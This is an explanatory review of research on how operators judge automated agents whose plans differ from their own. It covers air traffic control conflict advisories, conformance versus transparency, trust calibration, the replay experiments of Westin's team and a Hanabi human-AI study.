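# Trusting AI agents whose plans differ from their operators' plans: conformance and transparency

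## Why does it matter that an agent plans differently from its operator?

An automated agent proposes or carries out a course of action for an operator, the person who supervises it and answers for the result. The two can reach different plans for the same problem, and the operator must then decide whether to accept a plan that he or she would not have chosen. Much of the evidence about that decision comes from air traffic control, where it has been studied closely by human factors researchers, who examine how people work with technical systems. People who hand work to agents built on language models now face the same decision.

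When two aircraft are due to pass closer than the rules allow, air traffic controllers call it a conflict and resolve it by changing the heading, altitude or speed of one or both. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes a simple conflict in which two aircraft of the same type fly at the same speed on tracks that cross at right angles, and will reach the crossing point together unless someone acts. Suppose the controller would turn aircraft A so that it passes behind aircraft B. The agent instead issues an advisory to turn aircraft B, earlier and by a smaller angle. An advisory is a specific action that the controller can accept, change or reject.

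Both solutions are safe. If one aircraft turns by an angle θ when both are at distance d from the crossing point, their closest distance is √2 × d × sin(θ/2), ignoring the time the turn takes. To keep the two 5 nautical miles apart, a controller who acts 30 miles before the crossing has to turn A by about 14 degrees. An agent that acts at 60 miles can turn B by about 7 degrees instead. Other solutions also work, such as turning each aircraft slightly, and Westin points out that any of them can be mathematically optimal, depending on which criteria the calculation includes and how it weights them.

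Operators may reject an agent that plans differently from them. In 1969 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended highly automated air traffic control, to be running between 1995 and 2020, with machines doing roughly 75 to 80 per cent of the tasks. As *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) recounts, that did not happen, and controllers still resolve conflicts themselves. Controllers have resisted new tools partly because of unreliable algorithms and false warnings. Westin suspects that another reason is a mismatch between the tools' strategies and the controllers' own, and cites a study which concluded that controllers rejected one American conflict detection tool in conflict situations because it did not reflect how they managed conflicts.

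### Five reasons why plans differ

At least five different things could produce an advisory to turn B by 7 degrees. The sensible response depends on which one did, but the advisory looks the same on the controller's screen in every case.

The agent may have different goals from the operator. Conflict-solving algorithms usually minimise a cost function, a formula that scores each solution on quantities such as extra distance and fuel burn. Controllers, on Westin's reading of the research, look for solutions that take little effort and stay safe without further attention, which is why many like to put one aircraft behind the other. They also tend to keep aircraft further apart than the rules require. A controller who wants 8 miles in the example must turn A by about 22 degrees, so the agent's 7 degrees will look reckless even though the geometry is correct. The operator has to ask whose priorities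 should govern, which checking the agent's calculations cannot settle. If the cost function is wrong for the sector, someone should change it instead of disputing each advisory.

Differences in information are easier to deal with, at least in principle, because the agent and the operator can pool what they have. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested an optimised agent with controllers. The agent used data such as the position, speed and heading of each aircraft. Such data would not include a pilot's spoken report of a storm ahead of aircraft B, which would be a good reason to override the advisory. The agent's data can also include a change that the controller has not yet noticed. The operator should therefore find out what information each side is missing before judging either plan.

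An agent and its operator can also share goals and facts but model the task differently. Controllers tend to resolve conflicts one pair of aircraft at a time. The agent in that 2022 study instead used a method in which the destination attracts the aircraft and other aircraft repel it, like electrical charges. Models also differ in how far ahead they predict. The agent's early turn helps only if the forecast at 60 miles is right. If B had been about to slow down anyway, the conflict might have resolved without a turn. In this case, the operator needs a record of how often the agent's forecasts are right, and in which kinds of traffic. Nobody can compile that record in the few minutes before a conflict, so it has to be done during trials and training.

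An agent's plan is especially hard to judge when it differs from the operator's because the agent is more capable. Air traffic controllers usually settle for the first solution that is good enough, while an algorithm can compare many. Stefano Bonelli, who coordinated MAHALO, a European research project on machine learning for air traffic control, told SESAR JU, the partnership that funded the project, that such systems can weigh thousands of variables at once. If so, the operator cannot rework the plan in the time available and has to rely on the agent's record on similar problems. Westin notes that a single optimised heading can hide the reasoning behind it, which makes the solution hard for the controller to evaluate. The operator may then be unable to tell a mistake from a plan that is too good for them to follow.

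Finally, the two plans may differ and still be equally good. In the symmetrical example, turning A behind B takes the same angle and the same detour as turning B behind A, if the turn happens at the same moment in both cases. International right-of-way rules assign the turn to the aircraft that has the other on its right, though according to Westin controllers often choose without regard to them. Habits also vary by place. In tests of an earlier decision aid called CORA, controllers in Lisbon preferred sideways manoeuvres, while those in Malmö preferred changes of altitude. When two solutions are equally good, the operator can choose whichever takes less effort, and a designer can match the operator's habit without making the plan worse. Matching may help with acceptance, since *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reports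 that some controllers rejected valid solutions simply because these did not match their own strategy.

Several of these reasons can be at work in one advisory. Agreement also doesn't prove that the agent and the controller reason alike. Both can turn A behind B, one to save fuel and the other to save attention, and then choose different solutions to the next conflict. Westin argues that nobody can conclusively infer a strategy from a solution, although people routinely infer their colleagues' strategies this way.

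### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Operators who cannot check every plan have to rely on trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting an advisory or leaving the agent unwatched. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances permit. A controller may trust the agent but have no time to engage it. Time pressure can also lead a controller to accept an advisory despite disagreeing with it, which is a reason to measure agreement and acceptance separately, as *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* (Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, 2022) did.

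Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the agent can do. Overtrust exceeds the agent's capability and distrust falls short of it. Trust can be about right on average but wrong in most individual cases. If an agent is excellent with two aircraft and poor with five, a controller who gives every advisory the same moderate trust will trust it too little with two and too much with five. Lee and See therefore also ask how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and whether it applies to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole.

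Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These grounds correspond fairly well to the reasons for divergence. A track record helps an operator who suspects that the agent is better at the task, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent's cost function suits today's traffic. To judge that, the operator needs to know what the designers were trying to achieve. Trust that rests on only one of these grounds can be volatile, according to the research that Lee and See review.

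Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

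Appropriate reliance means following the agent's plan when it is better than the operator's own and overriding it when it is not. Accepting a worse plan is misuse, and rejecting a better one is disuse. A high acceptance rate is easy to measure, but it cannot show that operators are relying on an agent appropriately unless someone also establishes which plan was better in each case. For a conflict with four workable solutions, that may be a matter of opinion.

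### Conformance and transparency

One of the two main ways designers can respond is to make the agent plan as the operator would. Westin calls this strategic conformance, and defines it as the degree to which the automation's solution and apparent reasoning match the human's. The reasoning is "apparent" because the controller sees only the automation's behaviour and infers the rest. In the example, a conformal agent would advise turning A behind B, with the margin this controller likes. The match may be only approximate, since controllers do not always solve the same problem the same way.

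The other response is transparency, the degree to which a system lets the operator see what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. A transparent agent would still advise turning B, but it would also show the headings that lead to a conflict as red zones on the display. It might also state its separation distance, the minimum distance its solution aims to keep between the two aircraft.

The MAHALO project aimed to find out whether designers should pursue conformance, transparency or both. Its *High-level questions* contrast a high-conformance agent that mimics the controller with a low-conformance agent that proposes more optimised solutions. The project team crossed the two properties in a table, which *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) reproduces with a nickname for each cell.

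| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| **Low conformance** | "Stupid AI": the agent does something strange and the operator does not understand why | "Peculiar AI": the agent does something strange but the operator understands why |
| **High conformance** | "Confusing AI": the agent does the right thing but the operator does not understand why | "Perfect AI": the agent does the right thing and the operator understands why |

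In the "stupid" cell, the controller meant to turn A but sees only an advisory to turn B, with no explanation. The controller must work out the reason or reject the advisory, and under time pressure rejection is tempting even if the plan is good. When the display adds the red zones and the separation distance, the same advisory becomes "peculiar". The controller may still dislike it, but can now see that a small early turn keeps the aircraft apart, and can object to something specific, such as the margin. In the "confusing" cell, the agent advises turning A behind B and gives no reason. The nickname seems to overstate the trouble, since controllers who see their own plan already have a reason for it. Westin expects operators in such cases to assume that the automation followed the same rationale, which may be false. In the "perfect" cell, the agent advises the same plan and explains it, so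 the controller can check that assumption.

Bonelli and colleagues presented the table as a hypothetical trade-off, and MAHALO's later trials with working controllers only partly supported it. Its wording is also a weakness, because "right" in the lower row means "as the operator would do it" and "strange" in the upper row means only "differently from how the operator would do it". An agent that copied a controller's bad habit and explained it clearly would therefore count as perfect, while one that found a better plan than the controller's would count as peculiar at best. The table describes what the operator experiences, not whether the plan is good, which is what appropriate reliance depends on.

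### What a conformal agent can add

The case for conformance is that a rejected plan improves nothing. If an agent's plans would shorten detours by 10 per cent and controllers follow one in ten of them, the average saving is about 1 per cent. A conformal agent, which always plans as its operator would, avoids that problem, but it can add speed and not better plans. Westin does not expect a conformal system's solutions to be better than the human's. He expects the benefits to be faster work, a lighter mental load and a greater willingness to use the system at all. Consistency might be another benefit, because a model built from an expert's own rules applies them more consistently than the expert does. But the model also has the expert's blind spots. Westin and colleagues write in their 2022 study that for decision aids to achieve their potential, their solutions will have to differ from the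 ones people prefer.

Westin warns that conformance can also conceal poor performance, because familiar behaviour can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how good the underlying strategy is. A designer who makes an agent plan like its operator to reduce disuse may therefore encourage misuse. The operator also loses a second opinion if the agent always proposes the plan the operator already had.

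Westin offers some ways around this. An agent could keep to the operator's general style while suggesting solutions the operator had not considered. It could also conform during training to win acceptance, then gradually shift towards a better strategy. He also observes that an agent able to predict what its operator would do, and to judge whether that is suitable, could object when it is not, and that the objection may be worth more than agreement. In their guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues similarly recommend optimising the solution, adjusting it to the individual's preferences where feasible and appropriate, and explaining any departure from them. This is easiest to apply where people can agree on the best solution. Where they cannot, Cocchioni and colleagues would give the operator's preferences more weight.

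## How is transparency defined and measured?

Cocchioni and colleagues recommend explaining a departure from the operator's preferences, which could mean drawing a diagram, writing a sentence or showing how the algorithm works. Researchers call all of these transparency. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 32 papers on robots and simulated characters. Some of the papers used "transparency" and others "explainability", "expressivity" or "predictability", but the definitions shared the broad idea that an agent reveals its inner workings to a person.

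### Three things called transparency

One kind of transparency is a display of the situation and its constraints, such as the red zones that mark conflicting headings on a controller's screen. Ecological interface design represents constraints as sizes, shapes and colours that an operator can take in at a glance. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, describe a display for supervising several unmanned vehicles. A larger icon means the vehicle can reach the target sooner, and a more solid icon means it is better suited to the mission. An operator who wonders why the agent passed over the nearest vehicle can see that its icon is faint. Such a display would be useful even without an agent, because operators can check any plan against it, including their own. But red zones can't show why the agent chose one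 safe heading over another.

An explanation of a single decision can fill that gap. For the advisory to turn aircraft B, it might read "turning B now adds less distance than turning A later". The controller can read this quickly, and it answers the question they are likely to have, but it may not be the real reason for the advisory. Some methods produce explanations after the decision by fitting a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single case, and the simple model can misdescribe the complex one. Similar doubts apply to the written reasoning of language models.

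Designers can also give people access to the system's internal workings. For a conflict-solving agent, that would mean showing its cost function and the weight it puts on each quantity. This is easy to do when the model is small. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018), some participants saw a "clear" model for predicting apartment prices, with its formula on the screen, while others saw only a black box.

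A neural network has too many internal numbers for anyone to read, so somebody has to translate them first. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tried this with lay people who were writing instructions for their own chatbots. For empathy, for example, they had a small language model answer the same questions under compassionate instructions and under detached ones. They then subtracted the model's average internal activity during the detached answers from its average during the compassionate ones. The difference is a direction inside the model that represents empathy. They measured how far a user's instructions pushed the model in that direction, and showed the user a predicted empathy score on a chart before the user talked to the chatbot. Users of such a system still see only a display, so they have to trust the people who designed the translation.

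Transparency also has an older engineering sense that is nearly the opposite. A remotely operated robot is transparent in this sense if its operator can forget that it is there. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls this "seeing-through" and contrasts it with "seeing-into", which makes the agent more noticeable. An operator who has to judge an agent's plan needs "seeing-into" transparency.

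### The Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model

Chen and colleagues offer the most widely used account of what an operator should see. They define transparency as how well the interface helps the operator comprehend the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their model borrows from research on situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is going on around them. Mica Endsley divided this into three levels, which are perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what will happen next. Chen and colleagues list the information about the agent that would support each level. The table applies their three levels to the advisory to turn aircraft B, assuming that B is to pass behind A.

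| Level | What the operator sees | Possible text for the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goal and proposed action | "Goal: keep A and B at least 5 miles apart. Action: turn B by 7 degrees now, 60 miles before the crossing." |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Without a turn, A and B reach the crossing together. Of the options compared, this turn adds the least distance. Calculation excludes pilots' weather reports." |
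| 3 | The predicted outcome and its uncertainty | "Closest distance: 5.2 miles. Range: 4.8 to 5.6 miles if B's speed is within 1 per cent of the forecast." |

The level 3 figures, which follow from the geometry of the example, make the early turn look less attractive. If B flies 1 per cent faster than forecast, it will pass 4.8 miles from A, which breaks the 5-mile rule. The same error has less than half the effect on a 14-degree turn at 30 miles, because it has less time to build up. A controller who saw only the first two levels would have no reason to worry about this risk.

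How the display presents uncertainty also matters. Chen and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people find numerical probabilities confusing, and that designers should consider ranges and graphics instead. They cite an experiment on automated air traffic control in which Bass and colleagues drew the uncertainty in speed and heading around the aircraft. This worked better than showing a single probability, even when the display also showed the logic behind it. Adding each aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy further.

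The level 2 statement about weather reports reflects another idea from Chen and colleagues. One project they describe is a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot, with an interface meant to show what information the robot lacks. With a similar note on the screen, a controller who has just heard about a storm ahead of B could see at once that the agent had not taken it into account.

An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the proposed action and projected outcome may be enough without the reasoning. They also don't expect more transparency to always produce more trust, because showing clearly that an agent is unreliable should make the operator trust it less.

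### Predictable and legible motion

An agent can also reveal its plan through the way it moves, without any display. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early from the motion.

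Both inferences rest on the assumption that the robot moves efficiently. An observer who assumes this will find a path less probable the more it costs, for example in distance:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of path)

The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one. To infer the goal, the observer applies Bayes' rule to the part of the path they have seen:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

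A partial path is evidence for a goal if continuing to that goal would waste little effort. Legible motion makes the true goal highly probable as early as possible.

Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two cups. Both are 40 centimetres ahead of its hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the target, and counts one unit of cost for every 2 centimetres. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, then after 10 centimetres of forward movement it is only 2.5 centimetres right of centre. It is now 30.9 centimetres from the right-hand cup and 32.5 from the left-hand one, so the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of about 69 per cent.

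Now suppose that the hand first moves diagonally until it is in line with the right-hand cup, and then goes straight ahead. After the same 10 centimetres of forward movement, the cups are 30 and 36.1 centimetres away, and the probability that the hand is reaching for the right-hand cup is about 95 per cent, so the observer can infer the goal much sooner. But the whole path is 44.1 centimetres long instead of 41.2, so an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only about a quarter as probable as the straight one. The diagonal movement makes the arm more legible but less predictable, and Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the two properties can conflict.

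Exaggerating a robot's motion makes its goal clearer only up to a point. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a path could depart from what an observer would expect and tested the resulting motions on novice users. Legibility rose as long as the motion stayed within the limit. Beyond it, the motion confused users and made them less confident that they knew the robot's goal.

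The same trade-off could arise with aircraft. A controller in the next sector who sees B turn by 7 degrees at 60 miles might take it for a minor course correction. A 20-degree turn would show sooner that B was avoiding something, but it would also lengthen the detour and surprise anyone who knew a smaller turn was enough. A designer therefore has to know whether the observer already knows the agent's goal. Planning researchers treat both properties separately from explicability, which is how closely the agent's behavior matches what the operator expects. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) adds explanations that correct the operator's model of the agent.

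### How researchers measure transparency

The amount of information on the screen is the easiest aspect of transparency to measure. All 17 experiments in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues compared less information with more, and eight of them used the levels from Chen and colleagues' model. Those eight typically started with the basic plan, then added the reasoning, then the projections and uncertainty. If operators do best with everything on the screen, this design can't show whether the projections would have been enough without the reasoning. Earlier reviewers also noticed that researchers disagreed about which information belonged to which level, so results from different experiments are hard to compare.

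The amount of information an interface provides does not measure what the operator gets from it. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation.

Another approach is to ask people how well they understand the agent. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations written by a language model to accompany charts of an AI system's decisions. People rated their understanding and trust higher when they had the explanations, and those whose rated understanding rose most also tended to report the largest rise in trust. This finding is useful if the aim is to get people to use a system, but people would give the same ratings after reading a fluent but wrong explanation if they didn't notice it was wrong.

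Ratings can also miss real improvements. Researchers often measure situation awareness with SART, a questionnaire in which operators rate their own awareness, or with SAGAT, which involves pausing the simulation and asking operators factual questions about it. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study that used both, in which transparency improved the SAGAT answers but not the SART ratings. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

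A more demanding test is whether people can predict what the agent will do next. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners, of whom 73.9 per cent manually reviewed the changes their AI agents made and 67 per cent checked the agents' reasoning or logs. It nevertheless concludes that people who review an agent's actions can't necessarily anticipate or verify them. The chatbot designers in Karny and colleagues' experiment misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed, although the experiment compared their guesses with the model's internal activity, which is itself only a prediction of how the chatbot will behave in conversation. The chart of the model's internals increased the designers' trust but didn't change how they revised their instructions.

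Appropriate reliance depends most on whether operators catch the agent's errors. To measure this, researchers need cases where they know the agent is wrong. Chen and colleagues classify the possible results using signal detection theory, which separates correct detections from false alarms. Accepting a correct plan is a hit, and overriding it is a miss. Accepting a wrong plan is a false alarm, and overriding it with a correct one is a correct rejection. If the operator spots the error but replaces the plan with another wrong one, the researchers count the result simply as an error.

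Controllers' results on correct and incorrect advisories need to be reported separately, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If 95 of 100 advisories are correct, a controller who accepts all of them will be right 95 per cent of the time but miss every mistake.

### Why understanding an agent may not help people catch its errors

The experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 3,800 participants in all, measured both how well people predicted a model's output and how well they detected its errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. Some believed that it used two features of each apartment and others that it used eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. The model made the same predictions in every version, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how it was presented. In the first experiment, people guessed what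 the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The other two were unusual, such as one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model got their prices badly wrong.

People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely when it was right, and people who could see a formula were worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people with a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. The effect did not appear in a third experiment, in which participants made their own estimate before they saw the model.

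This may be because the formula took attention away from the apartment itself. People who had worked out the model's answer may also have anchored on it, so that their own estimates started from the wrong number. Predicting an agent and catching its errors are different tasks. Someone who knows the formula can calculate the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms and still not notice that it is too high. Likewise, a controller could understand an agent's reasoning perfectly and still accept an advisory that sends aircraft B into a storm, if the agent had no data on the storm and the controller didn't know about it.

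Extra displays can compete for professionals' attention too. Skraaning and Jamieson, in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), ran three experiments with licensed operators in a nuclear power plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators detected more process deviations when the displays showed the automation's activity beside the individual components. In the third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant, and operators who had dedicated screens showing its activities detected fewer deviations and checked system information less often, although they did not report a heavier workload. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate only if they were good at controlling their attention.

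There is also good evidence that transparency can improve performance. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice about uninhabited vehicles, and higher transparency increased both their accuracy and their trust. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen and colleagues report consistent performance improvements in their own experiments. The review by van de Merwe and colleagues includes studies in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

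The findings may disagree partly because the evidence of an error was in different places. In several of the vehicle experiments, participants had to judge plans on criteria such as speed, coverage and capability. The transparent display showed how the plans did on those criteria, so seeing more of the agent's reasoning also gave participants more evidence against a bad plan. In the apartment experiments, the evidence was in the apartment rather than the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a fourth experiment in which some participants also saw a message flagging the unusual apartments. With that message, people who could see the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes than those who could not.

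## Do operators accept plans that match their own?

To test whether operators prefer plans like their own, researchers need an agent that plans like a particular person. Designers of earlier air traffic control tools such as CORA tried to build in controllers' habits but could not guarantee that a solution would match what a given controller would have done. The team behind MUFASA, a European research project, avoided this problem by not using an algorithm. They recorded controllers solving conflicts by hand, disguised the recordings and played them back as advice from an automated system. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports early results, and Westin's thesis, *Strategic Conformance*, gives a full account.

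### The replay experiment

Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Westin describes them as experienced, but they averaged 2.5 years of experience and none had more than ten. Three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a control tower instead of handling aircraft en route.

In the first week, each controller handled 16 short traffic scenarios without advice. Each scenario lasted two minutes, ran at four times normal speed and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft, along with other traffic. Controllers could change headings and speeds but not altitudes, and a display coloured the headings that would lead to a conflict. The team created the 16 scenarios from four designs, rotating each to produce four versions and renaming the entry and exit points so that controllers would not notice the repetition.

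In the fourth week, the same controllers worked through the scenarios again, this time with advisories. Half of the advisories were conformal, meaning they repeated the controller's own earlier solution to the same scenario. The other half were nonconformal and came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently, for example by turning the other aircraft or by changing speed instead of heading. All of them were safe. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory, and then rated their agreement with it from 1 to 100. The team told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to find solutions they preferred. In later interviews, the controllers said they had not recognised the replayed solutions as their own.

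One controller's own solution could serve as nonconformal advice for another, so the two kinds of advice were probably about equally good. This is an advantage over comparing a human-like agent with an optimised one, where familiarity and quality would vary together. But even the nonconformal advice came from a person who worked at the same centre. An optimising agent might propose plans that no controller at Shannon would think of, and the MUFASA results don't show how often controllers would accept those.

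Controllers accepted 337 of 512 advisories, or 65.8 per cent. The table shows the results by type of advice and by traffic complexity, which the team varied by changing the number of aircraft in the sector. The agreement ratings are standardised, so zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation.

| | Accepted | Mean response time | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conformal advice** | 75.0% | 4.9 seconds | +0.23 |
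| **Nonconformal advice** | 56.6% | 5.9 seconds | −0.23 |
| **High complexity** | 74.6% | 5.1 seconds | +0.16 |
| **Low complexity** | 57.0% | 5.7 seconds | −0.16 |

All three differences between conformal and nonconformal advice were statistically significant. If matching had no effect on acceptance, a gap in acceptance at least this large would occur in about one in 200 such experiments (p = 0.005).

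Controllers responded faster to conformal advisories partly because they accepted them more often, and accepting an advisory took 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 for rejecting one. But they were also faster with conformal advisories both when they accepted them (4.4 seconds against 5.0) and when they rejected them (6.0 against 7.2). A one-second difference is small, though it may mean that familiar advice takes less effort to judge.

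The team also varied what happened if a controller did not respond. In one condition the system did nothing without the controller's consent, and in the other it carried out the advisory after 15 seconds unless the controller rejected it. Controllers seldom let the time run out, so the two conditions were almost the same in practice, and Westin combined them after finding no difference. He gives a total of 512 advisories, but the 16 assisted runs he describes per controller would make only 256. Each controller may have done the runs once in each condition, which would account for the difference.

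### Did time pressure cut evaluation short?

Busy traffic raised acceptance by 17.6 percentage points, almost as much as conformance did (18.4). Westin suggests that this may be "premature closure", in which people under time pressure settle on an answer before fully evaluating it. Several controllers said in the interviews that when they were busy, they felt "driven" by the display and cut short their own assessment of the conflict. Controllers also tended to respond faster in busy traffic, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

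If controllers evaluated advice less thoroughly when they were busy, they should also have been worse at telling conformal advice from nonconformal. The agreement ratings give some support for this. The gap between ratings of the two kinds was 0.61 standard deviations in light traffic and 0.33 in busy traffic, though this difference too could be chance (p = 0.095). But conformance affected the other measures, acceptance and response time, slightly more in busy traffic, which is the opposite of what would be expected if busy controllers had looked less closely at the advice.

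Other explanations are possible. A controller watching 14 aircraft benefits more from help than one watching five, and so might sensibly accept a workable plan and move on. Controllers also rated their agreement with the advice higher in busy traffic, which suggests that they were not just giving in to it, although they may have rated it highly because they had already accepted it. Finally, two of the four basic scenarios were always busy and the other two were always quiet, and each had its own conflict geometry, so the busy scenarios may have contained conflicts where the advice was easier to agree with.

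The experiment can't show whether hasty acceptance would be dangerous, because every advisory was safe to accept without checking.

### Why did controllers reject their own solutions?

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 conformal advisories, so they apparently disagreed with their own strategies a quarter of the time. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number of rejections as 61.) This limits what conformance can achieve. If every advisory in the experiment had been conformal and controllers had still rejected a quarter, there would have been 128 rejections instead of 175, a reduction of only about 27 per cent.

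Some of the "own" solutions may not have matched very well. Westin expected controllers to be quickest to reject the advice least like their own, but they rejected nonconformal advice more slowly than conformal advice. He takes this to suggest that some of the rejected conformal advisories were poor matches. Controllers had recorded their solutions while still getting used to an unfamiliar tool, and may have thought of better ones by the fourth week. The later paper *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) reports that the conformal advice mixed exact copies with "averaged" patterns from the four versions of a scenario, so controllers who rejected averaged advice were not rejecting an exact replay.

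Controllers may also be inconsistent. The team later analysed how controllers solved the same conflict repeatedly and found that they were fairly consistent in broad strategy but not in details such as the exact heading. A controller who always turns aircraft A behind aircraft B might still reject an advisory to do so if the turn looks too wide on that occasion.

A dislike of advice from machines, or from anyone, could also explain the rejected replays, because it would lower acceptance of conformal and nonconformal advice alike. To test this, Westin ran a second experiment with five controllers from two Swedish centres, who averaged 8.7 years of experience. The screen labelled the advice as coming from a human controller in one session and from automation in the other. Each controller received one conformal and one nonconformal advisory under each label. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories,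 rejecting only a conformal one labelled as coming from automation.

This experiment is a weak test of bias because the controllers rejected almost no advice. It was also too small for statistical tests, and the team lost part of the simulation data for one of the five controllers. At MUFASA's overall rate, there would have been about seven rejections in 20, so something else about the situation must have affected the controllers' decisions. The simulation ran at half the speed of the first one, and controllers had 30 seconds to respond instead of 15, which should have made it easier to find an alternative. Westin suspects that the controllers decided to accept everything. Two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

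The five participants' questionnaire answers slightly favored the human adviser. On average, they thought the "human" solutions were safer and closer to what they would have done themselves, although the solutions under the two labels were identical. Two of the five gave neutral answers to every question, so the preference came from only three people. This suggests that a label can affect how similar a plan seems to an operator's own, but it doesn't show that the label affects whether anyone accepts the plan.

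Controllers may also have rejected their own solutions because they could not see from the display why the advice made sense. Westin tested this with nine Swedish trainees and two versions of the display. The simpler one showed which headings would cause a conflict at the aircraft's current speed. The richer one showed this for the aircraft's full speed range, so each conflicting aircraft appeared as a triangle whose shape indicated where that aircraft was and how close it was. Each trainee received four advisories, one conformal and one nonconformal on each display.

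The trainees accepted 26 of the 36 advisories, 13 of 18 on each display. They accepted 14 of the 18 conformal advisories (77.8 per cent) and 12 of the 18 nonconformal ones (66.7 per cent). Acceptance was also higher for conformal advisories in the first experiment, but here the difference was two advisories, and the team found no statistically significant effect on acceptance, agreement or response time. The trainees did say that the richer display made the reasoning behind a solution easier to understand, though they also found it more cluttered.

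With samples this small, the null results do not rule out a useful effect of either the label or the display. In the second experiment, the conformal advice may also not have matched how trainees worked on the richer display, because the team had recorded their solutions on the simpler one and some trainees used speed changes more on the richer one. Although the triangles gave a better picture of the traffic, they did not explain why the system had suggested one solution over another, which a puzzled controller would want to know.

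Imperfect matching and inconsistent controllers seem the most likely of these explanations, because both have some direct evidence. The follow-ups provide no good evidence that the label or the display caused the rejections. The same small team ran all three experiments, and only the first showed a clear effect of conformance on acceptance.

### A test with a card game

Researchers have studied a similar question with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build five piles of cards in order. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and players can communicate only through a limited supply of hints about colour or number. They therefore develop conventions about what a hint implies. The game suits research on conformance because, as *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes, designers build rule-based Hanabi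 agents to follow human styles and conventions of play.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two artificial partners. SmartBot was the best rule-based agent of the time. Other-Play had learned the game by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Its training method was designed to stop it from developing private codes that strangers could not follow. Each of 29 people played three games with each partner without knowing which was which. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

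The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and thought it was the better player. They were divided only on mental workload, and comments suggested that some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up trying to cooperate with it. One player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

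Three players scored 24 out of a possible 25 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

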